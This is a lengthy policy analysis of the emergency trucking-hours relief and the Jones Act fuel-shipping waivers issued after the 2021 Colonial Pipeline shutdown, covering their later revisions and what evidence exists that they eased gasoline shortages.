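Nobody knows what the relief from trucking rules changed. FMCSA's *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023), a rule that narrowed this kind of relief, acknowledged that the agency had no specific quantitative evidence that emergency exemptions had made roads less safe. A much larger exemption ran for over two years during the pandemic, but the data the agency collected then were too limited to analyze the effect on safety.

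This is weak reassurance, because the Transportation Department collected so little information that it could hardly have found evidence of harm. In *Federal Motor Carrier Administration Issues Temporary Hours of Service Exemption* (2021), the department promised to monitor drivers' hours and conditions throughout the Colonial relief. Yet in the declaration it issued that day, it suspended all of Part 395, including the rules that make drivers record their hours. It also suspended the rest of Parts 390 to 399 and did not ask companies to report crashes.

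The relief probably added some risk, because long hours without enough sleep make drivers tired, and tired drivers crash more often. A tanker crash can also be much worse than an ordinary one. North Carolina officials made that point to FMCSA in 2025 when they opposed the propane exemption, saying the state had seen significant crashes involving liquid fuels. The total harm in 2021 was probably small, since the relief was short and many companies may have avoided it, though a single fire could have made the harm large.

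### The 2023 rule

FMCSA cut back the automatic relief in October 2023. A declaration by a governor or by FMCSA now suspends only the limits on driving and duty hours, for 14 days instead of 30. The agency first proposed five days, but 22 of the 29 commenters objected that this was too short. A presidential emergency declaration still suspends all of Parts 390 to 399 for up to 30 days. Governors also kept a broader power for shortages of heating fuel.

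Governors had been applying the old rule too broadly. FMCSA cited one declaration that covered all interstate shipments in December to help get toys to shops for Christmas, and another that covered gasoline to encourage travel after the pandemic. Under the new definition, driver shortages and other market conditions generally don't count as emergencies unless they immediately threaten human life.

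A repeat of the Colonial shutdown would still qualify as an emergency. When state officials asked FMCSA to add cyberattacks to the definition, the agency replied that its wording, which includes any "occurrence, natural or man-made", could already cover them. Under the current rule, automatic relief from a 9 May declaration would end on 23 May instead of 8 June, but FMCSA can set a later end date when it issues the declaration. Little useful relief would be lost, because FMCSA believes that limits on hours are the main constraint on drivers in an emergency.

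Several states and trade groups told FMCSA that 14 days was too short because they had to ask for an extension before they knew how long an emergency would last. In January 2026 the agency proposed going back to 30 days, which could save at most $2,600 a year in paperwork (Federal Register, 2026). The limit was still 14 days in mid-August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Automatic relief from regulations*.

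### Relief in 2025 and 2026

FMCSA has continued to use the narrower power for fuel. In May 2025 it lifted the limits on hours for drivers taking motor fuel to Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska, where spring planting had raised demand while terminals had outages and pipelines were under maintenance. FMCSA's *Regional Emergency Declaration and Extension of State Emergency Declarations* (2025) expressly counted time spent waiting to load as direct assistance, which matters when dozens of trucks are queuing at one terminal. The relief could last about seven weeks, until 30 June.

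Winter storms and a power cut at a Pennsylvania refinery led to relief from trucking rules for heating-fuel drivers from 12 December 2025. FMCSA later extended the relief to 14 March 2026 in 15 states (CCJ, *Heating fuel emergency extended in 15 states*, 2026). A second declaration, on 23 December, followed a pipeline break and a refinery shutdown in the Midwest (FMCSA, 2026).

The agency has been less consistent about relief outside declared emergencies. In December 2025 it refused the propane sellers' request for a recurring winter exemption because they had not shown that drivers would be as safe as under the normal limits on hours. Five months later, during a fertilizer shortage, it waived the limits for some farm deliveries, finding that this would probably be at least as safe as the normal rules. It is hard to see how longer hours could meet that test for fertilizer but not for propane,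 unless the waiver's narrower scope made the difference.

In September 2026, FMCSA issued a 90-day nationwide waiver for gasoline and diesel drivers. The war with Iran and Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries had pushed the average price of diesel to a record $6.29 a gallon, according to *US temporarily eases curb on working hours for fuel truck drivers* (Shepardson, 2026). The agency said it acted "in anticipation" of the need for longer hours.

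This waiver has looser grounds than the Colonial relief but stricter terms. It limits drivers to 16 hours of work in any 24, whereas the 2021 declaration set no maximum, and companies with a poor safety rating cannot use the waiver. The driver in the example could still fit both trips to the port into a 15-hour day if the waiver also allows 12 hours of driving.

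## Why were only two shipments cleared under the Jones Act?

Homeland Security cleared only two shipments because it decided that American ships could carry most of the fuel that companies had asked to move. Companies also asked late, and most lost interest once the pipeline restarted. Both cleared shipments went to New York Harbor, although most of the empty gas stations were in the Southeast.

Longer shifts for truck drivers help only if a port has fuel for them to collect. The Gulf Coast had plenty of fuel, and a tanker can carry it to New York in six or seven days, according to *Valero Secures Biden's First Jones Act Waiver for Foreign Tanker* (Dlouhy, 2021). But it was difficult to find a ship that could legally make the trip.

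### What the law requires

The Jones Act reserves cargo moving between two US ports for ships that Americans built, own and crew. The rule applies even with a stop at a foreign port on the way (MARAD, *Domestic Shipping*). In May 2021 a foreign tanker could therefore take gasoline from Louisiana to Europe, or from Europe to New York, but not from Louisiana to Savannah.

The power to waive the Jones Act comes from a separate law, now 46 USC 501, which began as an order President Roosevelt signed five days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress revived the power in 1950 for the Korean War and required only that a waiver be "in the interest of national defense". Officials often read that phrase broadly. *Jones Act Waivers—Again* (Papavizas, 2026) lists waivers for a single tow by a Canadian tug and for shipments of molten sulphur. But officials also refused requests with no link to defence,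 including some where an American ship was prohibitively expensive or a cargo was about to spoil, according to Winston & Strawn, the law firm where Papavizas works.

The law allows military and civilian waivers. Homeland Security must grant a military waiver if the Defense Secretary requests it. It may grant a civilian waiver at its own discretion, but only after MARAD finds that no qualified American ships are available to meet the defence need.

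Congress tightened both waiver routes on 1 January 2021, four months before the attack on Colonial, when it passed the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021 over President Trump's veto. Until then the Defense Secretary could ask for a waiver without any check on whether American ships were available, and the Trump administration had used that route after hurricanes Harvey and Maria in 2017. The U.S. Code's *Waiver of navigation and vessel-inspection laws* (2021) required the secretary to point to "an immediate adverse effect on military operations" and confirm to Congress that there were too few American ships.

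Each waiver on the civilian route could now last no more than 10 days. Homeland Security could extend it up to a total of 45 days for any one set of events. A ship's owner or operator also had to report the voyage to MARAD within 10 days of its end.

Empty filling stations did not obviously threaten military operations, so the Biden administration used the civilian waiver process, which required surveying the American fleet first.

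### From no requests to two approvals

On 10 May, the fourth day of the shutdown, customs officials said they had received no waiver requests, as Gardner (2021) reported in *No Jones Act Waiver Requests in Wake of Pipeline Shutdown, US Says*. The next day MARAD asked the owners of American ships what they could carry within the Gulf and up the East Coast. It wanted answers the same day, according to USDOT (2021), and finished the survey that day but did not publish the results.

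On 12 May the White House invited requests from companies that could show there were too few American ships to carry their fuel. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas approved the first waiver that night and the second a day later. His department named neither company. Reporters learned from shipping sources that they were the refiners Valero and Citgo, and the Maritime Administration's published list of voyages later confirmed the names.

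| | First waiver | Second waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12 May | 13 May |
| Company | Valero | Citgo |
| Ship | Nave Titan (Panama) | Forres Park (Hong Kong) |
| Loaded | St. Charles, Louisiana, 11 May | Lake Charles, Louisiana, 13 May |
| Unloaded | Stapleton, New York, 21 May | Linden, New Jersey, 28 May |
| Cargo, according to press reports | Gasoline and jet fuel | Diesel, or a mix of diesel, gasoline and jet fuel |

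Valero chartered the Nave Titan on 7 May to store fuel it could no longer send up the pipeline, not to make a delivery, according to Sanicola's *Valero Charters Tanker for Storage as Cyber Attack Shuts U.S. Pipeline*. By MARAD's dates, the ship had loaded the day before Mayorkas signed the waiver, which gave Valero a head start over any company that still had to find a tanker.

Other companies were preparing too. The fuel trader GE Warren had provisionally booked a foreign tanker, the Agioi Fanendes, for $900,000, but dropped the booking on the morning of 13 May, just after the pipeline restarted. That morning, S&P Global reported that charterers had stopped seeking waivers, though Citgo still got one that night.

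### The seven refusals

The company that received the first waiver had asked to move eight cargoes on foreign ships. Mayorkas approved one as "urgently needed" and refused the other seven because American ships were available "in the near term". He gave these reasons in a letter to the company dated 12 May, which Argus Media obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and described in *US denied some Jones Act waivers in May* (2021). The company's name is blacked out, but MARAD's list suggests it was Valero.

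On 14 May he wrote again about one of the seven and gave a different reason. The ship would not arrive until 1 June, and the pipeline's restart had "significantly changed the longer-term outlook". Argus therefore attributes six refusals to the availability of American ships and one to the fuel arriving too late.

One request was refused for lateness, which is easy to defend because the cargo would have arrived almost three weeks after the pipeline restarted. The other six refusals are harder to judge, because a shipbroker told Argus that every suitable American tanker near the Gulf Coast was already booked.

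### When is a ship available?

The American fleet had nearly 60 ocean-going tankers. Colin Grabow, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimated that about 44 of them might help, after excluding those that carried chemicals or served Alaska and the West Coast. He told Fabian and Dlouhy (2021), in *White House Open to Use of Foreign Ships to Ease Fuel Crunch*, that only some of those would have been near the Gulf and not under contract.

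Many American ships were also idle because the pandemic had cut demand for fuel. Overseas Shipholding Group, which owns Jones Act tankers, said a third of the fleet of tankers and barges was laid up. Returning an idle tanker to service would take at least 10 days, the company said in gCaptain's *U.S. Fuel Supply Response Slowed by Mothballed Oil Tankers*. Owners wanted charters of at least three months before reactivating one, according to Argus Media, and no one needed a ship that long to cover an outage of a few days.

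To a shipbroker, a ship is available if a customer can hire it now, which rules out a tanker that another company has booked or one that needs 10 days of work. The waiver law uses broader language. MARAD must find that "qualified United States flag capacity" is not available and identify any actions that could make it available. On that reading, a tanker chartered to an oil company still counts if the company could send it to the East Coast.

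In a letter to President Biden on 13 May, Mike Roberts, president of the American Maritime Partnership (AMP), a trade group for American shipowners, wrote that a significant number of American tankers had been free when the pipeline shut down. He said fuel shippers then "snapped up virtually all" of them, and some later cancelled because they expected waivers. As far as AMP knew, none of the American tankers under charter had been diverted to bring replacement fuel to the East Coast. The letter appears in FreightWaves' *US maritime group fears waiver abuse by fuel shippers*. If Roberts was right, a company could have helped cause the shortage of American ships and then truthfully said that none were available for hire.

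Roberts was hardly neutral, since he was also an executive at the shipping company Crowley, and the published extracts don't name any ships or charterers. But Argus Media's *US issues Valero Jones Act waiver, open to more* supports part of his account, reporting that companies chartered several of the available ships soon after news of the shutdown broke.

Shippers also had a financial reason to prefer foreign tankers. American ones typically cost about $5 a barrel more, according to Fabian and Dlouhy, who reported that many traders seemed to be holding out for waivers. On a typical cargo of 300,000 barrels, the extra cost comes to $1.5 million. S&P Global's figures suggest a much smaller gap. American tankers were earning about $50,000 a day and foreign ones somewhat under $40,000, a difference of perhaps $200,000 over a two-week round trip.

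So the shipbroker and Mayorkas may both have been right. Without MARAD's survey results, it's impossible to tell how many ships Homeland Security was counting or who had chartered them. It is also unclear whether Valero later sent any of the six cargoes on American ships. If it didn't, the refusals led to no fuel deliveries and no work for American crews.

### Why did the two approved cargoes pass?

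MARAD found that no American ship could meet the dates the companies had given for the two approved cargoes. By supplying those dates, the companies could partly set the standard American ships had to meet. An American tanker could hardly have met the loading date for fuel already aboard the Nave Titan.

Winston & Strawn's *Coastal Pipeline Jones Act Waiver Post-Mortem* (2021) criticized MARAD for not asking whether those dates mattered to national defence. The firm also pointed out that neither MARAD nor Homeland Security had publicly explained what defence need a fuel shortage created. Homeland Security's statements called the waivers "in the interest of national defense" but left out the word "necessary", which is in the law.

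The firm is right about the wording, but the government had been just as vague after hurricanes, and a strict reading would rule out waivers for most civilian fuel shortages. The defence test had little effect on the decisions in May 2021. Homeland Security consulted the Defense Department about both requests, but the reasons Mayorkas gave for refusing cargoes were about ships and arrival dates.

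### What shortage did the Citgo cargo relieve?

Citgo planned to ship about 200,000 barrels of jet fuel, gasoline and diesel, according to *Second Jones Act Waiver Granted to Citgo After Colonial Outage* (Sanicola and Heavey, 2021). Argus later described the delivery as a cargo of diesel. The cargo field is blank on MARAD's list, so the list can't confirm either description.

If the shipment was diesel, it did not help drivers looking for gasoline. It also went to the wrong place to help them, because Linden is at the northern end of Colonial's system, in a region that could import fuel from abroad and had about average gasoline stocks before the attack.

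The Forres Park arrived on 28 May, 11 days after Colonial reported normal flows. Diesel takes about 19 days to travel through the pipeline from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, so diesel that entered it on the day of the restart would have arrived around 31 May, about three days after the ship. It's not clear why the ship took 15 days to make a voyage that normally takes about a week. At the usual speed, it would have arrived around 20 May.

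The cargo most likely topped up northern tanks that had missed five days of pipeline deliveries. Refilling them was useful, but it was not the emergency Biden described when he promised to get more fuel to where people needed it. Homeland Security approved this shipment one day before it told the other company that a cargo due on 1 June would be too late. The department may have expected the Forres Park to arrive much sooner than it did.

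Valero's cargo is more likely to have helped. It reportedly included gasoline, and it reached Stapleton, on Staten Island, on 21 May, when parts of the Southeast were still recovering. A delivery to New York can help North Carolina indirectly, because Colonial's customers can take more of their gasoline off the pipeline farther south if the north has another supply. No one has shown that this happened, and even a full tanker of this size holds only about as much fuel as Colonial can carry in three hours.

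### Blanket waiver, targeted waivers or no Jones Act?

Refiners wanted a temporary blanket waiver, which would have let any foreign tanker carry fuel to the East Coast without a separate application. Their trade group, AFPM, argued that this would move more fuel sooner. It also warned that Gulf Coast refineries might have to cut production if they ran out of fuel storage.

Speed was the best reason for a blanket waiver. A tanker that left the Gulf on 9 May could have reached the East Coast by about 16 May, when many stations in North Carolina were still out of fuel. But Homeland Security would have needed MARAD to find that the entire American fleet could not carry the fuel, and that finding would have been hard to justify while some American tankers were available. By 10 May, no company had asked for any waiver either.

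Shipowners accepted targeted waivers. They feared "disaster arbitrage", in which traders use an emergency to move fuel at cheaper foreign rates even when the shortage doesn't require it. Reviewing each voyage gave American ships the first chance at the work. Maritime unions also welcomed the decision to approve waivers one company at a time, according to The Maritime Executive's *Biden Approves Second Jones Act Waiver to Address Fuel Shortage* (2021).

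Cato objects to the Act itself and has long wanted Congress to repeal it. Grabow's count of tankers helps show why, since a law that keeps foreign ships out of domestic trade leaves few ships available when a pipeline fails. Without the Act, foreign tankers already loading fuel for export on the Gulf Coast could have sailed to Savannah or Charleston without a waiver.

That is a drawback, but the Act was not the only reason ships were scarce. A third of the American fleet was idle because of the pandemic. Supporters also value the Act because it keeps American shipyards and sailors in business in case of war, a benefit that can't be judged from one fuel shortage. Repeal also would not have shortened the voyage. Analysts at Height Capital Markets correctly expected the pipeline to be running before ships with waivers could finish the trip.

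### A tighter law after Hurricane Fiona

The next fuel waivers were for Puerto Rico, after Hurricane Fiona in September 2022. A BP tanker from Texas unloaded there on 2 October under a waiver. Two weeks later, two energy companies asked to bring in liquefied natural gas on a foreign ship. They applied on a Saturday, MARAD replied the next day, and Homeland Security approved the waiver within days, as Schuler (2022) reported in *MARAD Letter Reveals New Details About Latest Unusual Jones Act Waiver*. Customs officials also wanted to know whether any American ships were already carrying gas to the island, according to a letter from MARAD (2022).

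Congress tightened the civilian route again that December. The current text of the U.S. Code differs from the 2021 version in several ways:

| | In May 2021 | Since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that national defence requires a waiver | Homeland Security | The president |
| Minimum wait | None | 48 hours after Homeland Security publishes the request |
| What a waiver can cover | Whatever Homeland Security specifies | Specific ships |
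| Ships already carrying the cargo when the company applies | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Refusals | No duty to publish them | Homeland Security must publish its reasons within 48 hours |

These rules would probably have stopped Valero's shipment. Customs had no requests on 10 May and the Nave Titan loaded on 11 May, so Valero would have had to apply in the short time between. Even then, Homeland Security could not have approved the waiver until after the pipeline had restarted. But the public would have learned about the seven refusals within two days, whereas in 2021 it took a month and a records request.

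MARAD's list has no voyages under a waiver between the BP cargo and March 2026. But it omits the liquefied gas shipment, so it may be incomplete.

### The 2026 waiver

On 10 March 2026, shortly after the war with Iran began, Papavizas wrote that Jones Act waivers had become "almost no tool at all". A week later, Homeland Security issued a 60-day waiver covering at least 659 products on any route between US ports. It is now the longest waiver in the Act's history.

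The administration avoided the limits on civilian waivers by using the military route. The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, requested the waiver. The White House said it would help keep airfields and military bases supplied with fuel, particularly from the Gulf Coast, according to *Jones Act Waiver Issued in Response to Iran Conflict* (Pribyl, Kaasik and colleagues, 2026). The Biden administration could perhaps have made a similar argument in 2021, since Colonial carries jet fuel, but there is no sign that the Pentagon asked for a waiver then.

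The military justification looks weak for many of the voyages. Several ship operators gave vague explanations of how their voyages served national security or wrote "not applicable", according to the Office of Rep. Carbajal's *Jones Act Waiver Oversight Letter* (2026). A shipper who can't name any military purpose is using the Pentagon's route as a general exemption, which Congress tried to prevent in 2021 by adding the words about military operations.

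In August, after complaints from shipbuilders and their allies in Congress, the administration extended the waiver but narrowed it to 237 product categories. It also brought back the check for available American ships before each voyage. A company must now describe its ship, cargo and defence purpose. MARAD then surveys American owners, who normally have 24 hours to offer a ship, and the Department of War decides (Pribyl, Tenev and colleagues, 2026, *DHS Extends Jones Act Waiver Again and Adds Substantial Procedural Requirements*).

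The check made a large difference. MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026) counts about 300 waivers in the five months before the change and about 48 in the three months after it. The monthly rate fell from roughly 60 to 16, in line with the 73% drop in voyages reported in Murray's *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver* (2026). American ships could probably have carried some of the earlier cargoes, but the shorter product list must account for part of the fall, and the paperwork may have deterred some companies that needed a ship.

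The benefit to drivers is probably small. Analysts told Reuters that the waiver would lower gasoline prices by only pennies a gallon, when gasoline cost 93 cents more than before the war. The White House says the waiver has significantly increased domestic deliveries of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel. That could be true without lowering prices much, because moving fuel between American ports doesn't replace the oil that the world has lost.

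The latest extension runs from 16 November 2026 to 14 February 2027 and keeps the review of each voyage. AMP wants the waiver to end promptly. The Offshore Marine Service Association, which represents companies that serve offshore energy, argues that repeated extensions discourage investment in American ships, according to *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days* (Schuler, 2026).

The association also complains that details of approved voyages often appear weeks or months after the cargo has moved. Bloomberg Government found that foreign tankers had carried more than $40 million worth of petroleum products between US ports on voyages missing from the public reports (Schuler, 2026, *Foreign Tanker Voyages Went Unreported Under Jones Act Waiver, Bloomberg Finds*). In 2021, with only two fuel shipments to track, MARAD had a report on each within three days of its arrival.

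## Did the measures ease the shortage?

The measures probably eased the shortage a little. Restarting the pipeline ended it, and longer driving hours most likely sped up the recovery by letting trucks restock more stations each day. The fuel waivers don't appear to have added much gasoline, and both tanker cargoes arrived after the worst was over. No one has quantified the effect of any single measure, so the evidence is mostly the measures' timing and size and where trucks loaded their fuel.

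### How many stations ran out

The number of empty stations peaked around 14 May, two days after Colonial began its restart. These figures come from GasBuddy:

| Date | North Carolina | Virginia, Georgia and South Carolina | Total empty stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 7 a.m. | 24.8% | 13% to 15% | |
| 13 May | about 70% | about half | |
| 14 May | about 70% | about half | 16,200 |
| 15 May | little changed | | 13,400 |
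| 16 May | upper 50s | | 12,405 |
| 18 May | 47% | | |
| About 19 May | | | 8,700 |

In North Carolina, the share of gas stations without fuel rose fastest on 12 May, from 24.8% in the morning, as CNN reported, to 65% in a later count published in The Drive's *65 Percent of All North Carolina Gas Stations Run Dry*. The speed of the rise suggests panic buying, because a missed pipeline delivery can't empty that many stations in a few hours. Some of the increase may also have come from drivers reporting stations that had run out earlier.

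Some of the worst-hit cities were still getting fuel from Colonial. On 12 May, 78% of stations in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and 71% in Charlotte had no gasoline, according to Bloomberg's *3 out of 4 gas stations are dry* (2021). Oil & Gas Journal reported that Colonial had supplied both cities by running lines manually.

In Washington, DC, the shortage came later. A reporter at the White House briefing on 12 May said about one station in ten was out of fuel. The share was 79% the next day and 87% on 14 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. capital running out of gas, even as Colonial Pipeline recovers* (2021). The trucking relief and both fuel waivers covered the city before most of its stations ran out. These measures may have slowed the shortage, but they didn't come close to preventing it.

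Recovery took much longer than the shutdown. Colonial reported normal flows on 17 May but warned that terminals, wholesalers and retailers would need more time, according to OPIS, a fuel-price service. A week after the restart, the number of stations without fuel was still more than half its peak. Patrick De Haan, GasBuddy's head of petroleum analysis, had expected the recovery to take "a few weeks".

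### What happened to prices?

The national average for regular gasoline rose from $2.96 a gallon to $3.04 in the week to 15 May. Prices rose most on Colonial's route, by 21 cents in North Carolina and 9 cents in Washington, according to figures from the motoring club AAA reported in EnergyNow's *Massive replenishment begins to ease U.S. fuel shortages after hack* (2021). But crude oil prices were already rising before the attack, and people were driving more as the pandemic eased.

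The economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria estimated how much of the price increase the shutdown caused. They used daily city prices to compare the change in affected cities with the change elsewhere over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. They attributed 4 cents a gallon to the shutdown, according to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021). There was almost no effect until the end of the shutdown, and it persisted after the pipeline reopened.

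This estimate is better evidence than the raw price changes, but it probably understates the harm. Four cents is an average, so the effect may have been larger in North Carolina. Trucks took gasoline south from other regions, and some drivers hoarded fuel in places Colonial doesn't serve. If this raised prices in the comparison cities, the estimate is too low. Price is also a poor measure of this shortage because so many stations sold out, leaving some drivers unable to buy gasoline at all.

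The study also can't show whether the federal measures worked. The affected cities got relief during the same few days as the shutdown, so the 4-cent price effect already reflects everyone's response. Without the waivers, it might have been higher or the same.

Gasoline prices rose less in the 2021 shutdown than after the September 2016 leak, when they went up by more than 30 cents a gallon in Georgia, according to Hart Energy. Argus Media's *US spot fuel markets shrug off Colonial outage* gives reasons other than the waivers for the smaller rise. The world had too much refining capacity, and European refiners were already sending gasoline to New York. Colonial's main lines to Greensboro had also been running below capacity for most of the previous year because of the pandemic, and that spare capacity should have helped the company catch up after the restart.

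### How much could each measure deliver, and how soon?

Colonial's full capacity of 2.5 million barrels a day equals about 11,700 truckloads of 9,000 gallons each. The table compares the measures with that capacity. The trucking figures are illustrations, because no one recorded how many drivers used the relief.

| Measure | Possible volume | Time Colonial needs to carry it | When the fuel could arrive |
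|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial's manual deliveries | 967,000 barrels by 11 May | 9 hours | During the shutdown |
| Longer driving hours | 207,000 barrels a day for every 1,000 drivers who make a second trip | 2 hours | Within a day of 9 May |
| Heavier trucks | 31,000 barrels for every 1,000 loads | 18 minutes | From about 12 May, once states issued permits |
| Butane blending | Up to 1.2 million barrels | 12 hours | Once a terminal had butane and could blend it |
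| Two foreign tankers | About 500,000 barrels | 5 hours | 21 and 28 May |

The driving-hours figure assumes each driver delivers an extra 8,700 gallons a day, as in the earlier distant-port example. The figure for heavier trucks assumes 1,300 more gallons per load. The butane figure applies Regan's maximum of 5% to all the gasoline stored in the Lower Atlantic, so the real amount was almost certainly much smaller. The tanker figure adds Citgo's planned 200,000 barrels, about two hours of pipeline flow, to a typical cargo of 300,000 barrels for Valero.

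Colonial's manual deliveries were probably about twice as large as the two tanker cargoes combined, and they arrived at least ten days earlier. Among the federal measures, longer driving hours had the most potential to help quickly. But matching the pipeline would have taken about 12,000 drivers making an extra trip every day, and tanker companies were already short of drivers.

Sun Coast Resources, a fuel distributor, had 75 trucks carrying gasoline from terminals in Alabama and Georgia to stations as far away as Virginia, EnergyNow reported. If every truck delivered 9,000 gallons a day, which is optimistic over that distance, they would have supplied about 16,000 barrels a day, or roughly 1% of Line 1's capacity.

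Trucks mattered more after the restart. Giving each of the 16,200 empty stations one 9,000-gallon load would have taken about 3.5 million barrels, which Colonial can carry in a day and a half. It was harder to make those 16,200 deliveries on top of the usual ones to open stations.

### Where did the replacement gasoline come from?

DTN's *Truckers Shift to Overdrive During Colonial Pipeline Outage* (2021) provides the best evidence, a record of how much gasoline trucks loaded at terminals. DTN sells data to fuel companies, and its article praises the industry's response, but the loading figures are more useful than anything officials released.

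During the shutdown, truckers went to terminals that still had gasoline. Truck loadings in the Central Atlantic states reached the highest level in DTN's records, partly because trucks were taking fuel south. Trucks also carried gasoline out of the Gulf Coast and from states such as Illinois and Kentucky into Tennessee. In Charleston, which can import by sea, loadings more than doubled. Local panic buying caused some of these increases.

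The driving-hours relief was meant to allow these long trips. At the worst point, gasoline loadings at Lower Atlantic terminals were down 25% from the previous week. The number of empty stations was far out of proportion to that drop.

Getting fuel from terminals to stations was already difficult before the pipeline restarted. Argus Media's *Southeast US retail fuel delivery challenge grows* reported that David Alexander, who runs a North Carolina fuel distributor, said terminals in Charlotte and Greensboro had enough gasoline, yet 40% of the locations his company served had none. His trucks had to visit several terminals to fill customers' orders. Loadings in Charlotte later fell by half, so supplies there may have been tighter than he thought.

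Much of the fuel that came by sea did not need a waiver. Norfolk imported RBOB, the blendstock made for areas that require reformulated gasoline, which was already legal to sell there. Barges took gasoline from New York to the Carolinas and Georgia, where buyers paid more for it. Argus Media reported that customers had also booked American ships on the Gulf Coast before the government approved any foreign ones.

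Higher shipping rates also gave foreign tanker operators a reason to bring fuel from Europe, which the Jones Act allows. Average daily earnings for medium-sized tankers on the transatlantic route rose from $8,842 on 7 May to $20,382 on 11 May, according to *Transatlantic product tanker rates retreat as Colonial Pipeline reopens* in Lloyd's List. They fell by 36% over the next three days, as the pipeline restarted.

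Ports limited how much these shipments could help, and more ships would not have shortened the truck queue at Wilmington, North Carolina. The port had room for only two barges, and trucks faced a long wait to load, according to WTVD's *Fuel outages at NC gas stations continue to fall* (2021).

#### The effect of the restart

Loadings at Raleigh's terminals show how much the pipeline mattered. They had almost stopped on 12 May, surged the next day, and by 15 May were 27% above their highest level before the shutdown. Colonial had started pumping again, and no waiver change between 12 and 13 May could explain the surge.

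Atlanta and Macon, Georgia, were under the same fuel waiver and trucking relief. Atlanta is on Colonial's main route, and its loadings peaked on 14 May and were close to that peak again five days later. Macon gets its fuel from a smaller branch line, and its terminals were still short of fuel a week after the restart. If the waivers had been driving the recovery, the two cities should have recovered at a similar pace.

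Relief may still have helped Macon. Its stations could get gasoline by truck from Atlanta, and longer driving hours would have made that easier. DTN would have counted those loads in Atlanta.

Some direct evidence also suggests that truckers worked harder than usual. Loadings in the Lower Atlantic normally fall by 20% to 25% on a Sunday, when many drivers are off, but on Sunday 16 May they fell by only 10%. Drivers who had worked long days all week would have been close to the normal 70-hour limit by then, so relief from that limit probably helped. It may not account for the whole difference, since drivers with hours to spare could have worked that Sunday under the ordinary rules.

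### Were officials right that the measures were working?

On 12 May, Regan told reporters that "these waivers are working", but he had little basis for saying so. The wider waiver was less than a day old, so terminals had had hardly any time to blend butane, load the gasoline and send it to stations. He gave no example of a delivery that had depended on a waiver.

He had been more careful earlier in the same briefing, saying that "the waiver alone will not resolve the supply situation" but would help to alleviate shortages, according to the White House transcript. The two statements are compatible if by "working" he meant only that the waiver gave companies more options. But drivers looking for gasoline could easily have thought he meant that more was arriving.

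Buttigieg said, based on feedback, that the driving-hours relief had made a difference. This claim was easier to believe because drivers had been able to use the relief for almost three days. He only expected an effect from the other waivers, which he called "very new". But feedback from companies that wanted the relief is weak evidence of how much fuel was delivered because of it.

### What would settle the question?

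To separate the effect of the fuel waivers from that of the restart, a researcher would need daily figures for terminals' sales of gasoline that would have been illegal without the waivers. Large sales on 11 and 12 May would show that the waivers added supply while the main lines were down, but EPA didn't ask companies to report those sales. For trucking, the best evidence would be logs of trips beyond the normal limits, but FMCSA had suspended the rule that makes drivers keep logs.

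Another possible test is to compare Georgia, which could issue permits for heavier fuel trucks on Interstates, with South Carolina, which could not. About half the stations in each state were out of fuel on 13 and 14 May, so heavier trucks don't seem to have made a dramatic difference. But these are rounded figures for whole states, and South Carolina could also receive fuel through Charleston's port. A researcher could learn more by comparing stations close to the border.

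That approach is harder to apply to the fuel waivers. EPA chose the waiver area because it depended on Colonial, so places outside it had lost less fuel.

#### Studies of hurricanes

Hurricane waivers might seem to offer better evidence because there have been so many. EPA granted 60 fuel waivers from 2005 to 2015, 85% of them because of hurricanes, according to *Evaluating a Discretionary Safety Valve* (Aldy 2017), a preliminary study of how waivers affected prices and air quality.

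Harvard economist Joseph Aldy examined daily fuel prices by city and found that after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, gasoline in Richmond rose by more than 60 cents a gallon in the few days before the city got a waiver. Prices stayed high for several days and then slowly fell. They rose again when Hurricane Rita struck a few weeks later, even though Richmond still had a waiver.

Aldy could not tell whether the waiver had brought prices down after Katrina, because repairs to refineries and pipelines, or shipments from nearby markets, could also have lowered them. He also compared Richmond with Boston, Columbus, New York and Raleigh, none of which had a waiver. On 5 September, prices in all five cities were at least 70 cents higher than in mid-August. Of the other four cities, only Columbus had lower prices than Richmond at any point in the month he examined.

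This does not show that the waiver failed. Richmond may have drawn gasoline away from the other cities and raised their prices, or worried drivers may have filled up everywhere. The same problems make it hard to judge the effect of the 2021 waivers, and the timing makes it harder, because Colonial restarted the day after EPA issued them.

Other evidence from hurricanes is weaker. After a hurricane hit Louisiana and Mississippi later in 2021, EPA allowed more volatile gasoline there about two weeks before the summer limits ended. According to Argus Media's *RVP waiver fails to move US Gulf gasoline markets*, wholesale markets barely reacted because the waiver was small and brief, and fuel was hard to transport. After Hurricane Harvey, the Renewable Fuels Association (2017) told EPA that the Texas waiver was not giving drivers meaningful relief from rising prices. The association wanted a nationwide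 waiver that would help sell more ethanol, so it had a reason to call the existing one inadequate.

Beatty, Lade and Shimshack (2020) had much more detailed data, with prices from individual stations, and found no evidence of price gouging around hurricanes. But they studied the effect of storms, not waivers.

Even a clear result from a hurricane might not apply to the Colonial shutdown, because the problem in 2021 was transport rather than refining. Research on Colonial's two outages in 2016 is more relevant. In Chicago Booth's *Why Some Regions See Gas Price Surges After a Storm*, Birge, one of the researchers, explains that access to ships, railways and trucks can make a large difference to how a pipeline failure affects a city. A study of the 2021 waivers would have to account for that access before attributing a city's recovery to the government.

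### Cheap insurance or mostly for show?

Critics can make a good case that the measures were too small and too late. Together they could replace only a fraction of Colonial's flow, and the ships arrived after the pipeline was back to normal. Officials also had a political reason to act. On 11 May, as the shortage spread, Kevin Book of the research firm ClearView Energy Partners said it was "hard for elected officials to do nothing" while pump prices were rising, according to Bloomberg's *White House Faces Rising Pressure as Gasoline Shortages Grow*.

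A politically useful measure can still be sensible, though, and not every measure came late. FMCSA acted before many stations had run out. EPA acted on the fifth day, when about 8% of stations in North Carolina and Virginia were empty. According to *The Impact of Waiving Environmental Regulations*, an account in The Regulatory Review of an earlier talk by Aldy, fuel waiver decisions have usually taken a week or two after a supply shock.

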